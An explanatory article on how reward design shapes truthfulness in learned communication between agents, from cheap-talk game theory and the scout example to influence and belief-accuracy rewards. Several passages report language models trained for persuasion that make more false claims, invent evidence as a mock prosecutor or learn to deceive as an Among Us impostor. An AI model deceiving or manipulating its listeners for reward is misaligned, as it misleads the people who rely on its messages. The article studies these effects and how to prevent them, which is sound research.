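# Training objectives and mechanisms that keep learned communication truthful

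## Speakers, listeners and the incentive to send false messages

Learned communication is the exchange of messages between artificial agents that learn how to use those messages during training, instead of following a code written by a programmer. One agent, the speaker, has information that the other, the listener, lacks. The speaker sends a message, and the listener receives it and acts. The subject draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, and on the economic theory of strategic communication, which dates mostly from the early 1980s.

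Training by reward teaches a speaker to repeat messages that have raised its reward and drop those that have not. When the speaker and listener have different objectives, a false message sometimes raises the speaker's reward. Researchers have proposed many ways to make true messages more rewarding than false ones. Some change the speaker's reward, some check its claims against the facts, and others compare its reports with those of other agents or let it build a reputation.

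All of these depart from a base case that economists call cheap talk, in which messages cost nothing to send, commit nobody to anything and cannot be checked on arrival. A plain text channel between two programs is cheap talk unless someone adds a cost, a commitment or a way to check messages. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, observes that machine-learning researchers tend to treat the channel as one more trainable component and ask whether a useful protocol emerges. Whether the listener has any reason to believe the messages is a separate question that depends on what the speaker stands to gain.

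### How messages acquire meaning

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with bookkeeping. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry for every pairing of a situation and an action, and each entry is a running estimate of what that action pays in that situation. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and moves the entry a little way towards that number:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

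The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. It occasionally tries another, because it learns nothing about actions it never takes. Experimenters usually make these trials rarer as training goes on. Larger systems, including language models, use a neural network instead of the table, but training still makes the actions that earn more reward more frequent.

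This procedure doesn't assign meanings to messages. The speaker learns which message to send as it would learn any other action, and the listener learns how to act after each message. Suppose a site is equally likely to be good or bad, the speaker can send one of two arbitrary symbols, A or B, and both agents get a reward of 1 when the listener visits a good site and −1 when it visits a bad one. The speaker starts by picking symbols at random, and by chance sends A at 60% of the good sites and 40% of the bad ones. A site announced with A is then good 60% of the time, so visiting after A earns 0.2 on average, and the listener gradually learns to visit when it receives A. Sending A now raises the expected reward at good sites and lowers it at bad ones, so the speaker sends it more often at good sites and less often at bad ones, which makes A a more reliable signal. After enough rounds A means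 "good", though B would have come to mean "good" if the speaker had happened to send it more often at good sites at the start.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a speaker that learns from a table and a listener that always responds as well as possible to the speaker's current habits. It proves that when the two share the same interests, messages that carry no information are unstable, because any small accidental link between message and fact increases the reward, and learning strengthens that link. In 1,000 simulated runs with 21 possible facts, each starting from meaningless messages, every run ended with at least 98% of the gain that full information would bring, but none reached 100%. The speaker's experimentation causes the shortfall. Because some messages are only trials, the listener discounts all of them a little. The speaker then learns to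 exaggerate to compensate, and extreme facts end up sharing a message.

The loop depends on the speaker and listener benefiting from the same visits. If the speaker instead gets a reward of 1 for every visit, it also gains by sending A at bad sites, and it begins to do so. Visits after A are then no longer worthwhile, so the listener stops making them, and A again carries no information about the site.

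### The scout example

The remedies can be compared using a single numerical example. A scout inspects a site, learns whether it is good, and can then tell a listener "good" or "bad". Without the scout, the listener knows only that a site is good with probability 0.3. The listener gains 1 by visiting a good site, loses 1 by visiting a bad one and gets 0 by staying away. The scout earns 1 from any visit and 0 otherwise.

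Without a credible message, the listener's expected payoff from a visit is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, so it stays away. Visiting makes sense only if the listener thinks the probability that the site is good is at least 0.5.

If the scout were honest and the listener believed it, the listener would visit only the good sites, and both agents would average 0.3 per site. At a bad site, however, the scout earns 1 by saying "good" and 0 by saying "bad". A scout that always says "good" therefore earns 1 per site as long as the listener believes it, while the listener averages −0.4. A listener that learns from its losses or works out the scout's incentive will stop visiting, which leaves both agents with 0.

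A better code would not solve this problem. The scout's reward does not depend on the quality of the site, so it sends whichever message is most likely to bring a visit, whether the site is good or bad. For any visits to happen, every message the scout uses must bring them, so each must leave the listener believing that the site is good with probability at least one half. This is impossible because the listener's beliefs must average 0.3 over all the messages it receives.

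Game theorists call a pair of behaviours an equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, and they call this one a babbling, or uninformative, equilibrium. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, notes that every cheap-talk game has one. The scout's game has no other kind of equilibrium. The scout also loses from this, because it would earn 0.3 if it could be believed, so it would benefit from being able to bind itself in advance.

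### Four properties that pass for truthfulness

Truthful communication involves at least four properties, and a method that secures one of them may have no effect on the others. The properties coincide when there is one fact, two words and a scout that is never mistaken, but in more complex cases each can hold without the others.

A message is literally true when its accepted meaning fits the facts. In laboratory experiments, researchers set that meaning by giving the speaker a message for each possible fact, and they count a lie whenever the message and the fact differ. Sobel cites work by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi and by Gneezy as examples. When agents invent their own code, its symbols have no meanings agreed in advance, so the experimenter has to infer them from how the speaker has used each symbol and how the listener responds to it.

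A speaker can be truthful to its beliefs and still say something false. A scout with a faulty instrument, for example, can sincerely report a bad site as good. Sobel defines a lie by what the speaker believes, and he finds support in a study by Coleman and Kay, who asked people to judge eight stories. The stories varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The speaker's belief mattered most to whether people called the statement a lie. In small games the experimenter tells the speaker the fact, so belief and fact coincide and one count measures both kinds of truthfulness. With language models, the two can differ. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), separates deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false content because it lacks the ability to do better. To distinguish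 them, researchers need independent evidence of what the model takes to be true. They question it repeatedly and look for inconsistencies, or they examine the network's internal activity.

A message is informative if it changes what a rational listener should believe, and a false message can do that. If a scout says "bad" at every good site and "good" at every bad one, it always lies, but a listener that has worked out the pattern learns which sites are good. A scout that always says "good" tells the truth at 30% of sites, yet the listener learns nothing from it. Sobel shows more generally that one can relabel the messages of any informative cheap-talk equilibrium so that the speaker is dishonest and the listener, who knows the new labels, acts exactly as before.

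Experimenters measure informativeness in two ways. The first is mutual information, the average amount by which a message reduces uncertainty about the fact. Dividing it by the initial uncertainty gives a scale from 0, where the message reveals nothing, to 1, where it reveals everything. The second is how much the messages improve the listener's payoff, as a share of the improvement that full knowledge would bring.

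A true message can still be incomplete. "The site has water" may be true but omit that the road to it has washed away. Sobel calls a message true if the actual fact is among those it allows, and the whole truth only if it allows no other. An experimenter can therefore measure completeness by counting the possibilities a message leaves open, or by giving the speaker a list of facts and counting those it leaves out. A speaker that sends no false messages but chooses what to reveal is engaged in selective communication, which a test for false statements alone can't detect.

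Deception can overlap with all four. Under Sobel's definition, a message deceives if it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. A message can therefore deceive without being false, and a listener that ignores messages cannot be deceived. For example, a scout that always says "good" lies at 70% of sites but deceives no one once the listener ignores it. Chen and colleagues also require that the speaker gain. Under their definition, the signal gives the listener a belief that doesn't match the speaker's own, the listener acts reasonably on that belief, and the speaker benefits or stands to benefit. This definition does not refer to intention, which suits agents whose messages are a product of training.

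### When interests conflict only in part

The scout and its listener disagree completely about bad sites. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied milder disagreement. In the standard version of their model, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action that matches the number, and the speaker wants the action to be somewhat higher, by an amount called the bias.

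When the number can take any value, even a small bias makes exact reports unsustainable. If the listener believed them, the speaker would add the bias to every report, the listener would learn to subtract it, and the speaker would add more. Vague reports can be sustained, and Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the speaker in effect divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the number.

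Coarse reports can stay truthful because a lie would raise the listener's action too far above the one the speaker wants. Suppose the number is one of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, all equally likely, and the bias is 0.25. The speaker has two messages, "zero" and "more than zero". The listener responds to the first with the action 0 and to the second with 0.6, the average of the other five values. When the number is 0, the speaker wants an action of 0.25. The honest message leads to an action that is 0.25 too low, while the lie leads to one that is 0.35 too high, so the speaker does better by telling the truth.

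When the two sides' interests are closer, the speaker is tempted only by smaller lies, and finer intervals are enough to deter them. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that the equilibrium with the most intervals is the best one for both sides before the speaker learns the number, and that the listener's expected payoff in it rises as preferences become more similar. This is usually what people mean when they say that information falls as interests diverge. However, babbling remains an equilibrium at every level of bias, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular pair of agents will find the best equilibrium.

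### Learning agents with no mechanism added

*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) tested this with two learning agents. Each learned from tables of the kind described above and treated the other as part of its surroundings. The speaker saw one of the six values from 0 to 1 and sent one of six symbols, which had no meaning at the start. The listener then picked one of eleven actions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each agent's reward was minus the squared distance between the listener's action and the agent's own ideal action. The learning rate was 0.1, so an experience counted for less than 1% of an estimate after 23 further updates. Experimentation faded out over the run. Neither agent remembered earlier rounds, so the listener could not punish a lie later.

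Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. All the simulations converged, typically in under a million rounds.

The payoffs determine how much information the best equilibrium can convey at each level of bias, and with six values this can be calculated by hand. The last column below gives mutual information on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Bias | How the best equilibrium groups the six values, from low to high | Information conveyed |
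|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Each value has its own message | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | One, then two, then three | 0.56 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two, then four | 0.36 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | One, then five | 0.25 |
| Above 0.3 | All together (babbling) | 0 |

Condorelli and Furlan found that the agents' communication became steadily less informative as the bias grew, much as the theory predicts. The speaker conveyed full information only when the bias was close to zero, although doing so remains an equilibrium up to 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached the best equilibrium or the next most informative one. They tended to switch to a less informative equilibrium somewhat early, around the point where the speaker had almost stopped preferring the more detailed code. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium, and the agents babbled, apart from some imprecision near that threshold. Even where they fell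 short of an exact equilibrium, neither agent could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by responding better, compared with a loss of about 0.117 for a listener that knows nothing.

Two codes can have the same mutual information but differ in how much they help the listener. Calvano and colleagues describe a code that uses one message for the lowest and highest values and another for everything in between. With six values, that code scores 0.36, the same as the grouping of two and four in the table. But both of its messages leave the listener with an average of 0.5, the same as no message, so it doesn't help the listener, whereas the grouping of two and four removes 69% of the listener's expected loss. Condorelli and Furlan also report payoffs, so their result does not depend on mutual information alone. Training agents only to maximise mutual information could produce the useless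 code.

In one of Condorelli and Furlan's variations, where low values were more probable than high ones, the listener earned less than it would have by ignoring the speaker, and the speaker earned more. This cannot happen in equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect that ties between the listener's best actions contribute. The result is small and comes from a toy game, but it means that a listener that is still learning, or has learned badly, is not guaranteed at least the babbling payoff.

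Calvano and colleagues reached a different result from Condorelli and Furlan for biased speakers. They proved that their learning speaker, facing a listener that responds at once, never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the speaker pools the highest values under a shared message and keeps inflating its reports of the rest. It reports each of these values with a message previously used for a higher one, the listener adjusts, and the speaker shifts its messages again. Both sides nonetheless earn more than in the best equilibrium. The results probably differ because of the set-ups. Condorelli and Furlan let experimentation die out and have the listener learn at the speaker's pace, while Calvano and colleagues keep a little experimentation indefinitely and give the listener up-to-date knowledge of the speaker's behaviour. If the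 second set-up is closer to deployed systems, a biased speaker may be quite informative on average even though its messages have no stable relation to the facts, which would make its lies hard to count.

Calvano and colleagues also found that the learned code tends to settle on a natural vocabulary if departing from it slightly lowers the speaker's payoff, or if some listeners take messages at face value. Language models are an extreme case, since their words have meanings before the training in question begins.

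All this evidence comes from tables with a few dozen or a few hundred entries, but it is still useful as a baseline. Without intervention, simple learners convey roughly as much information as their incentives allow. The scout's incentives allow none, so any information that a method extracts from it is due to that method.

### Where a designer can act

The definition of cheap talk has three parts, and a designer can change any of them.

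The first place a designer can intervene is the speaker's reward. If the scout earned 1 for a visit to a good site and lost 1 for a visit to a bad one, its interests would match the listener's and honesty would be rewarded without any other mechanism. A designer can also attach a penalty to the message itself that varies with what the speaker knows, so that sending the message is evidence of that knowledge. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists this as signalling. Both methods require the designer to control the speaker's training and to have something to compute the reward from, such as the outcome of the visit or the state of the listener's beliefs.

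Claims can also be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) divides most of the theory into models of cheap talk and models of verifiable information, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Verification would completely solve the problem in the scout example. A scout at a good site would say so, a scout at a bad site could only stay silent, the listener would read silence as "bad", and the scout and listener would each average 0.3. Real checks take resources and miss some false claims, and when there are many facts instead of one, a speaker that cannot lie may still choose which ones to report.

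The remaining option is to change the rules of the interaction, which determine how many speakers report on the same fact, whether the same agents meet again, what the listener may do with a report, and whether the speaker can commit to a disclosure rule before it sees the site. These changes can leave the scout's preference for visits unchanged. They work by changing the consequences of a false "good", so they depend on the other agents behaving as the designer expects.

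## Rewarding speakers for influencing listeners

One early change to the speaker's training reward was the influence reward, which the speaker gets for changing what the listener does or believes, in any direction. Getting agents to start using the channel at all is surprisingly hard, and researchers introduced the influence reward for that purpose rather than to make messages truthful.

### Why the channel stays unused

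Early in training, a speaker chooses symbols at random, so the listener can't earn more reward by responding differently to each one. As long as the listener responds to them all in the same way, every symbol earns the speaker the same reward. The speaker therefore has no feedback to learn from and keeps choosing at random.

The two-symbol example in the previous section avoided this problem because good and bad sites were equally common, so even a slight correlation between symbol and site was enough to change the listener's decision. Suppose instead that 30% of sites are good, as in the scout example, and that the scout shares the listener's payoffs and so has no motive to lie. If the scout sends A at 60% of the good sites and 40% of the bad ones, a site announced with A is good only 39% of the time. The listener still does best to stay away, so the scout never finds out that A could be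 useful. A would affect the listener's decision only if the scout's rate of sending it were at least 7/3 times as high at good sites as at bad ones.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) argue in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that where one action is clearly best without communication, a listener should ignore any speaker whose messages are close to random. Designers often give agents a small reward for varied behaviour to keep them exploring, which makes the problem worse by pushing the speaker back towards random messages.

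### Paying the speaker for any effect

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the speaker a reward that does not depend on the task. After each message, the training program looks up how likely the listener now is to take each of its actions. It then substitutes the other messages that the speaker could have sent, holds everything else that the listener sees and remembers fixed, and averages the results, weighting each message by how often the speaker sends it. The average describes a listener that does not know which message the speaker chose. The reward is the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

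influence reward = Σ p(a | m) × log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

The sum runs over the listener's possible actions. p(a | m) is the probability of action a after message m, and p(a) is the average probability of that action over all messages. The reward is zero if the message makes no difference to the listener. Its average over many messages equals the mutual information between the speaker's messages and the listener's actions.

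Jaques and colleagues tested the idea in two video games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents collect apples for themselves. Each agent gains in the short run by being greedy, but all do better if they cooperate. The first experiment had no message channel, so agents influenced each other through their movements. One agent learned to move only when chasing an apple, so its movements told the others about apples they could not see.

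In the second experiment, every agent could also send symbols. The part of the network that chose symbols learned from a weighted sum of the task reward and the influence reward, while the part that chose movements learned from the task reward alone. In both games, these agents collected more apples for most of training than agents whose symbols were trained only on the task reward. In Cleanup, agents did best when the symbols were trained on the influence reward alone. In a third experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and computed its own influence from those predictions, so it no longer needed access to the listener's network.

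Jaques and colleagues argue that messages will influence a listener only if they help it, because the listener learns only from the task reward and can ignore the channel. Across 100 training runs per game, the more messages influenced an agent, the more reward it tended to earn, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument but is not strong evidence for it, because the runs differed in their training settings as well as their random starts, and a setting that makes all learning go well could raise both influence and reward. Jaques and colleagues also say that the result may depend on repeated interaction, in which a speaker that lies loses its influence, whereas lying might benefit a speaker in a single encounter.

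### Separate pushes for speaker and listener

Eccles and colleagues added separate training biases for the speaker and the listener. The speaker's bias, for positive signalling, favours sending different messages for different observations. The speaker does best when it uses all its symbols about equally often overall but is fairly predictable in any one situation. The listener's bias, for positive listening, favours reacting to messages. It rewards the difference between the listener's action probabilities and those it would have if the messages were blank. Each bias is meant to get one agent to treat the symbols as meaningful so that the other has something to learn from, but neither makes the communication good.

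In the test, the speaker saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols to the listener, which saw a second digit and had to name the sum of the two. Both received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A listener that ignores the symbols can only guess the speaker's digit, so it is right one time in ten. Eccles and colleagues ran each version 50 times and counted a run as good if its final reward was above 0.2.

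| Training | Share of good runs | Final reward in good runs |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0% | none (all runs stayed at about 0.1) |
| Influence reward for the speaker | 0% | none |
| Positive listening | 88% | 0.92 |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 0.99 |
| Both biases | 100% | 0.98 |

The influence reward, modelled on that of Jaques and colleagues, had no effect here. Eccles and colleagues suggest that if the listener responds to messages in a fixed way, the messages that change its behaviour most do not depend on what the speaker sees. The reward would then give the speaker no reason to send different messages for different digits, and without those differences the listener can learn nothing from the messages.

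In a harder game, one agent, the finder, could see a treasure at the end of a tunnel but not reach it, and the other, the collector, could reach it but not easily find it. Useful communication appeared in 28% of runs without the biases and in 94% with both. Eccles and colleagues then replaced the finder's messages with the symbol most closely tied to one particular tunnel, sent continuously regardless of where the treasure was. In a typical pair of agents, the collector reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average instead of 101. It had learned to follow the symbol, and did so just as readily when the symbol carried no information. Eccles and colleagues warn that agents trained with these biases may be easier to exploit outside fully cooperative tasks.

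### What the formula leaves out

The influence formula includes the message and the listener's actions but not the facts the message describes, so a believed lie scores the same as a believed truth. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes the same gap in terms of welfare, since the reward counts an effect on others whether or not anyone benefits from it.

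Suppose a scout has been honest so far, and a listener visits a site after hearing "good" and stays away after hearing "bad". If the listener visits 30% of sites, the scout earns log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits of influence for saying "good" and log₂(1/0.7) = 0.51 bits for saying "bad", whether the site is good or bad. At a bad site, lying therefore earns the scout more than three times as much influence as telling the truth, because visits are the rarer response. This advantage shrinks as "good" becomes more common and disappears when the scout sends each word half the time.

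The table compares five ways of reporting, for a listener that keeps trusting the scout.

| How the scout reports | Share of "good" messages | Average influence reward, in bits | Listener's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 30% | 0.88 | 0.3 |
| "Good" at all good sites and two in seven bad ones | 50% | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| By tossing a coin | 50% | 1.00 | −0.2 |
| The opposite of the truth | 70% | 0.88 | −0.7 |
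| Always "good" | 100% | 0 | −0.4 |

The reward discourages the scout from saying "good" every time, because a constant message changes nothing. But a scout that always lies gets the same reward as an honest one, and a scout that picks its message by coin toss gets a higher reward than either.

Jaques and colleagues would reply that no listener keeps trusting messages that are no more informative than a coin flip. That is true, and in the long run it rules out the last three rows, but not the second. In that row the word "good" is correct 60% of the time, so even a listener that knows the scout's habits exactly gains by visiting. The freedom to ignore messages ensures that they are useful on average, but not that they are true.

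The scout's own reward for visits makes things worse. If a visit gives it as much reward as one bit of influence, the two words give it equal reward only when two-thirds of its messages are "good". At most 45% of those can be correct, so an attentive listener stops visiting, and both agents' rewards return to zero.

In cooperative tasks, the task reward can keep a speaker honest, but only if the influence reward has a low enough weight. The standard defence of influence rewards is that researchers designed them for such tasks, where the task reward determines the direction of influence. If the scout shares the listener's payoffs, a false "good" at a bad site lowers its task reward by 1 and adds 1.22 bits of influence. Honesty therefore earns more total reward only if the designer values each bit at less than about 0.82. Above that weight, even a scout with no motive of its own to deceive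 will begin to lie.

Later work on cooperative agents has mostly kept the influence reward but changed which effects it counts. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, concentrates the agents' influence on key parts of the environment. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts how an agent's action will change its teammates' situation several steps ahead, then multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the team is doing better than expected. An action that disrupts a teammate and hurts the team therefore earns little. In a pursuit game, removing this multiplier cut the final score from 57.6 to 47.3. On three StarCraft maps, it cut the average win rate from 88.8% to 84.4%. That was still better than the 75.6% from ordinary training without any influence reward, though these agents all shared the same goal.

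The multiplier would not help with the original scout, whose reward rises with every visit. A filter based on that reward would let the scout's lies through. The designer needs to judge messages by something other than the speaker's interests, such as the listener's payoff or, with a belief-accuracy reward, the truth.

### Language models rewarded for winning an audience

Language models mostly avoid the start-up problem, because their words already have meanings and their listeners already react to them. Influence rewards have come back because sales, votes and attention are valuable. These rewards favor influence in a particular direction, the one that benefits the speaker, as the scout's reward for visits does.

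El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each text started from a real product description, candidate biography or news article. The model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the version most readers preferred, and the other also taught it to predict the readers' reasons. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to flag false claims. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

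The table gives the results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained version, in percentage points above 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain | Texts flagged as false, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
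| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims rose in five of six cases, but by very different amounts. Qwen's false posts nearly tripled, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. Llama's false sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, but three checks of the untrained model's pitches differed from one another by more than that. The paper's abstract reports Llama's increase as a "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, which came from the other training method. The abstract's election figures likewise combine one model's vote gain with the other model's disinformation.

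Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competition does not always increase falsehood. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated readers only by age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average, but election disinformation showed no average change. This is roughly what one would expect from a reward that ignores truth, because false claims then spread where a particular audience happens to like them. The readers also had no way to check a claim and no history with the speaker, so they lacked the protection that Jaques and colleagues relied on.

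The gains carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. These comparisons did not establish whether the false claims made the pitches more persuasive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. In one, a second model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. With open models that had only basic conversational training, this moved opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Yet when the researchers told a large model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. Persuasion was associated with the number of factual claims,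 whether true or false, so the falsehoods may have been a by-product of making more claims.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a speaker trained to act as the prosecutor in historical London trials, with a language model as the juror. The reward was essentially the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. With a sceptical juror, the speaker went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. Misrepresentation and false evidence were among the tactics most closely associated with large shifts in belief, but so was logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish it from the dishonest tactics. Training the speaker to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them but barely changed its behaviour. Penalising misconduct worked better,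 cutting the number of dishonest or coercive tactics per trial by more than half, but it made the speaker somewhat less persuasive.

A sincere speaker's influence can also do harm if the speaker's beliefs are wrong. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, studied Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify and vote out hidden enemies. They told models on the villagers' side, without training them further, to plan how to sway the other players. One model, Qwen3-4B, won 21% of its games without this instruction and 12% with it. When it also had to work out who the enemies were, it won 34%.

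## Rewarding speakers for the accuracy of listeners' beliefs

An influence reward pays for any change in the listener. A belief-accuracy reward pays only for changes that bring the listener closer to the truth. After each message, the training program looks up how much probability the listener now gives to the true state of affairs, multiplies it by a weight w, and adds the result to whatever the speaker earns from its task:

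speaker's reward = task payoff + w × (listener's probability on the truth)

Some versions reward the speaker for the change in this probability instead of its level. This does not affect which message the speaker chooses, because the listener's earlier belief is already fixed by then.

### How large the weight must be

Suppose the listener believes whatever the scout says. At a bad site, a scout that says "good" gets a visit, worth 1, but no accuracy reward, because the listener assigns no probability to the truth. A scout that says "bad" gets no visit but earns an accuracy reward of w. Honesty therefore earns more reward when w exceeds 1. At a good site, the scout has no reason to lie, since the honest message brings both the visit and the accuracy reward. The designer needs some idea of what the speaker gains by lying, because w must exceed that gain. If a visit were worth 10 to the scout,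 w would have to exceed 10.

A wary listener raises the threshold, because the reward responds to a message only as far as the message moves the listener's belief. At a bad site where "good" still brings a visit, honesty pays more if

w × (probability of a good site after "good" − probability after "bad") > 1

If a scout has been saying "good" at every good site and at three in seven of the bad ones, a listener that knows this gives a site announced as good a 0.5 probability of being good, just enough for a visit, and a site announced as bad a probability of 0. The weight must now exceed 2 to make honesty the better choice for the scout. A weight of 1.5 is enough to keep a scout honest if the listener already trusts it, but a scout with this record does better to keep lying as long as the visits continue.

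The reward does help with the start-up problem that influence rewards were meant to solve. In the earlier example, where a scout sends A at 60% of good sites and 40% of bad ones, the listener makes the same decision after either symbol, but its belief that the site is good is 0.39 after A and 0.22 after B. A belief-accuracy reward depends on those beliefs, so it rewards the scout for making its symbols more informative even before they affect any decision.

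Rewarding a speaker for the accuracy of the listener's beliefs makes its messages informative, but it makes them literally true only if the listener takes them at face value. A speaker that always lies still earns the full reward if the listener has learned to infer the truth from its messages.

### Beliefs or good decisions

A designer could reward the speaker when the listener chooses well, rather than when the listener's beliefs are accurate. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches in simulations. The listener picks one of three objects, drawn from nine that combine three colours with three shapes. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its two values. For example, green is worth 2 and a circle 1, so a green circle is worth 3. The speaker knows all the values and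 sends one message that gives a value for one colour or shape. The message can be false, and the listener takes it literally.

All the simulated speakers try to help the listener, and they differ only in how they measure success. The belief speaker's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the listener assigns to the true set of values. The action speaker's reward rises with the probability that the listener picks the best object available. The combined speaker's reward is the average value of the listener's pick, given the beliefs the message produces. Sumers and colleagues also had the action and combined speakers choose messages as if all nine objects were available at once.

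| Speaker | Objects it considers | True messages | Value of the listener's pick now | Average value over all possible choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Makes no difference | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action | The three on offer | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined | The three on offer | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| Action | All nine | 44% | not applicable | 0.75 |
| Combined | All nine | 53% | not applicable | 0.95 |

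The action and combined speakers lied about two-thirds of the time when they considered only the current choice, even though they had nothing to gain at the listener's expense. If the best of the three objects is a circle, saying "circles are worth 2" is false but gets the listener to pick it. The listener might then rely on that false belief in a later choice and pick a blue circle, which is worth −1. A speaker that considers all nine objects accounts for such mistakes, so it lies less.

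The speakers in the table choose with some randomness, so they favour better messages but don't always send the best one. When Sumers and colleagues removed the randomness, the combined speaker that accounted for all nine objects sent only true messages, and the listener averaged 1.28 over all choices. The action speaker was still truthful only half the time, because its only objective was to get the listener to choose the green circle, and "circles are worth 2" did that as well as "green is worth 2".

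The belief speaker's perfect record follows from its formula. A literal listener that hears a false value gives the true set of values zero probability, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But the speaker's honesty helped little. Every true message removes the same amount of uncertainty, so the belief speaker chose among them at random and often described colours or shapes that none of the available options had. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024), which tests language models in the same game, scores truthfulness and helpfulness separately. It counts a message as truthful if it gives a feature's real value, and as helpful if it raises the listener's expected reward.

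In a follow-up, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) varied the number of choices the listener would face from one to ten, and let the speaker give instructions as well as descriptions. In their model, speakers concerned mainly with the visible choice gave instructions or exaggerated, while those with more choices ahead preferred true descriptions. People seem more truthful than the model predicts. Participants in the *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) experiment regularly sent a true message when a false one would have earned more.

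Rewarding speakers when listeners make good decisions can produce honesty if the decisions are varied enough for a false belief to lead to a bad one later. The designer then has to know the listener's interests and the choices it will face. Rewarding speakers for the accuracy of listeners' beliefs requires less information about the listener, but the designer has to decide which beliefs matter.

### Crewmates and an impostor

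Sarkar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models with a belief-accuracy reward. The models played a text version of Among Us, in which four crewmates and one hidden impostor move around a small grid of rooms. Each player sees only what happens in its own room. The impostor kills crewmates one at a time, and the crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting the impostor out. Crewmates see nothing while working on a task, so they can miss a murder beside them. When someone reports a body, every living player speaks twice, using at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each time. The players then vote, and the one with the most votes leaves the game.

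Crewmates receive a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A crewmate can learn very little from this about whether a particular sentence helped, since it can vote correctly and lose or vote wrongly and win. Sarkar and colleagues therefore measured crewmates' beliefs during the discussion. Before the first message and between messages, the program queries each living crewmate's network about whom it would vote for and reads the probability assigned to each name, without affecting the game.

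These probabilities supply a training signal for listening. The program knows who the impostor is, and it adjusts each crewmate's network to reduce

listening loss = −log (the crewmate's probability on the true impostor)

The loss is zero when the crewmate assigns probability 1 to the right name and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Crewmates trained on this loss can learn what messages and observations imply, without examples of human play.

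The same probabilities supply a reward for speaking. The program adds up the living crewmates' probabilities on the true impostor, subtracts the total from just before the message, and pays the difference to the crewmate that spoke:

speaking reward = total after the message − total before it

Suppose three living crewmates assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to the true impostor, and after a message these become 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The total rises from 1.2 to 1.6, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.4. When Sarkar and colleagues trained impostors, they reversed the sign, so an impostor earned more by lowering this total.

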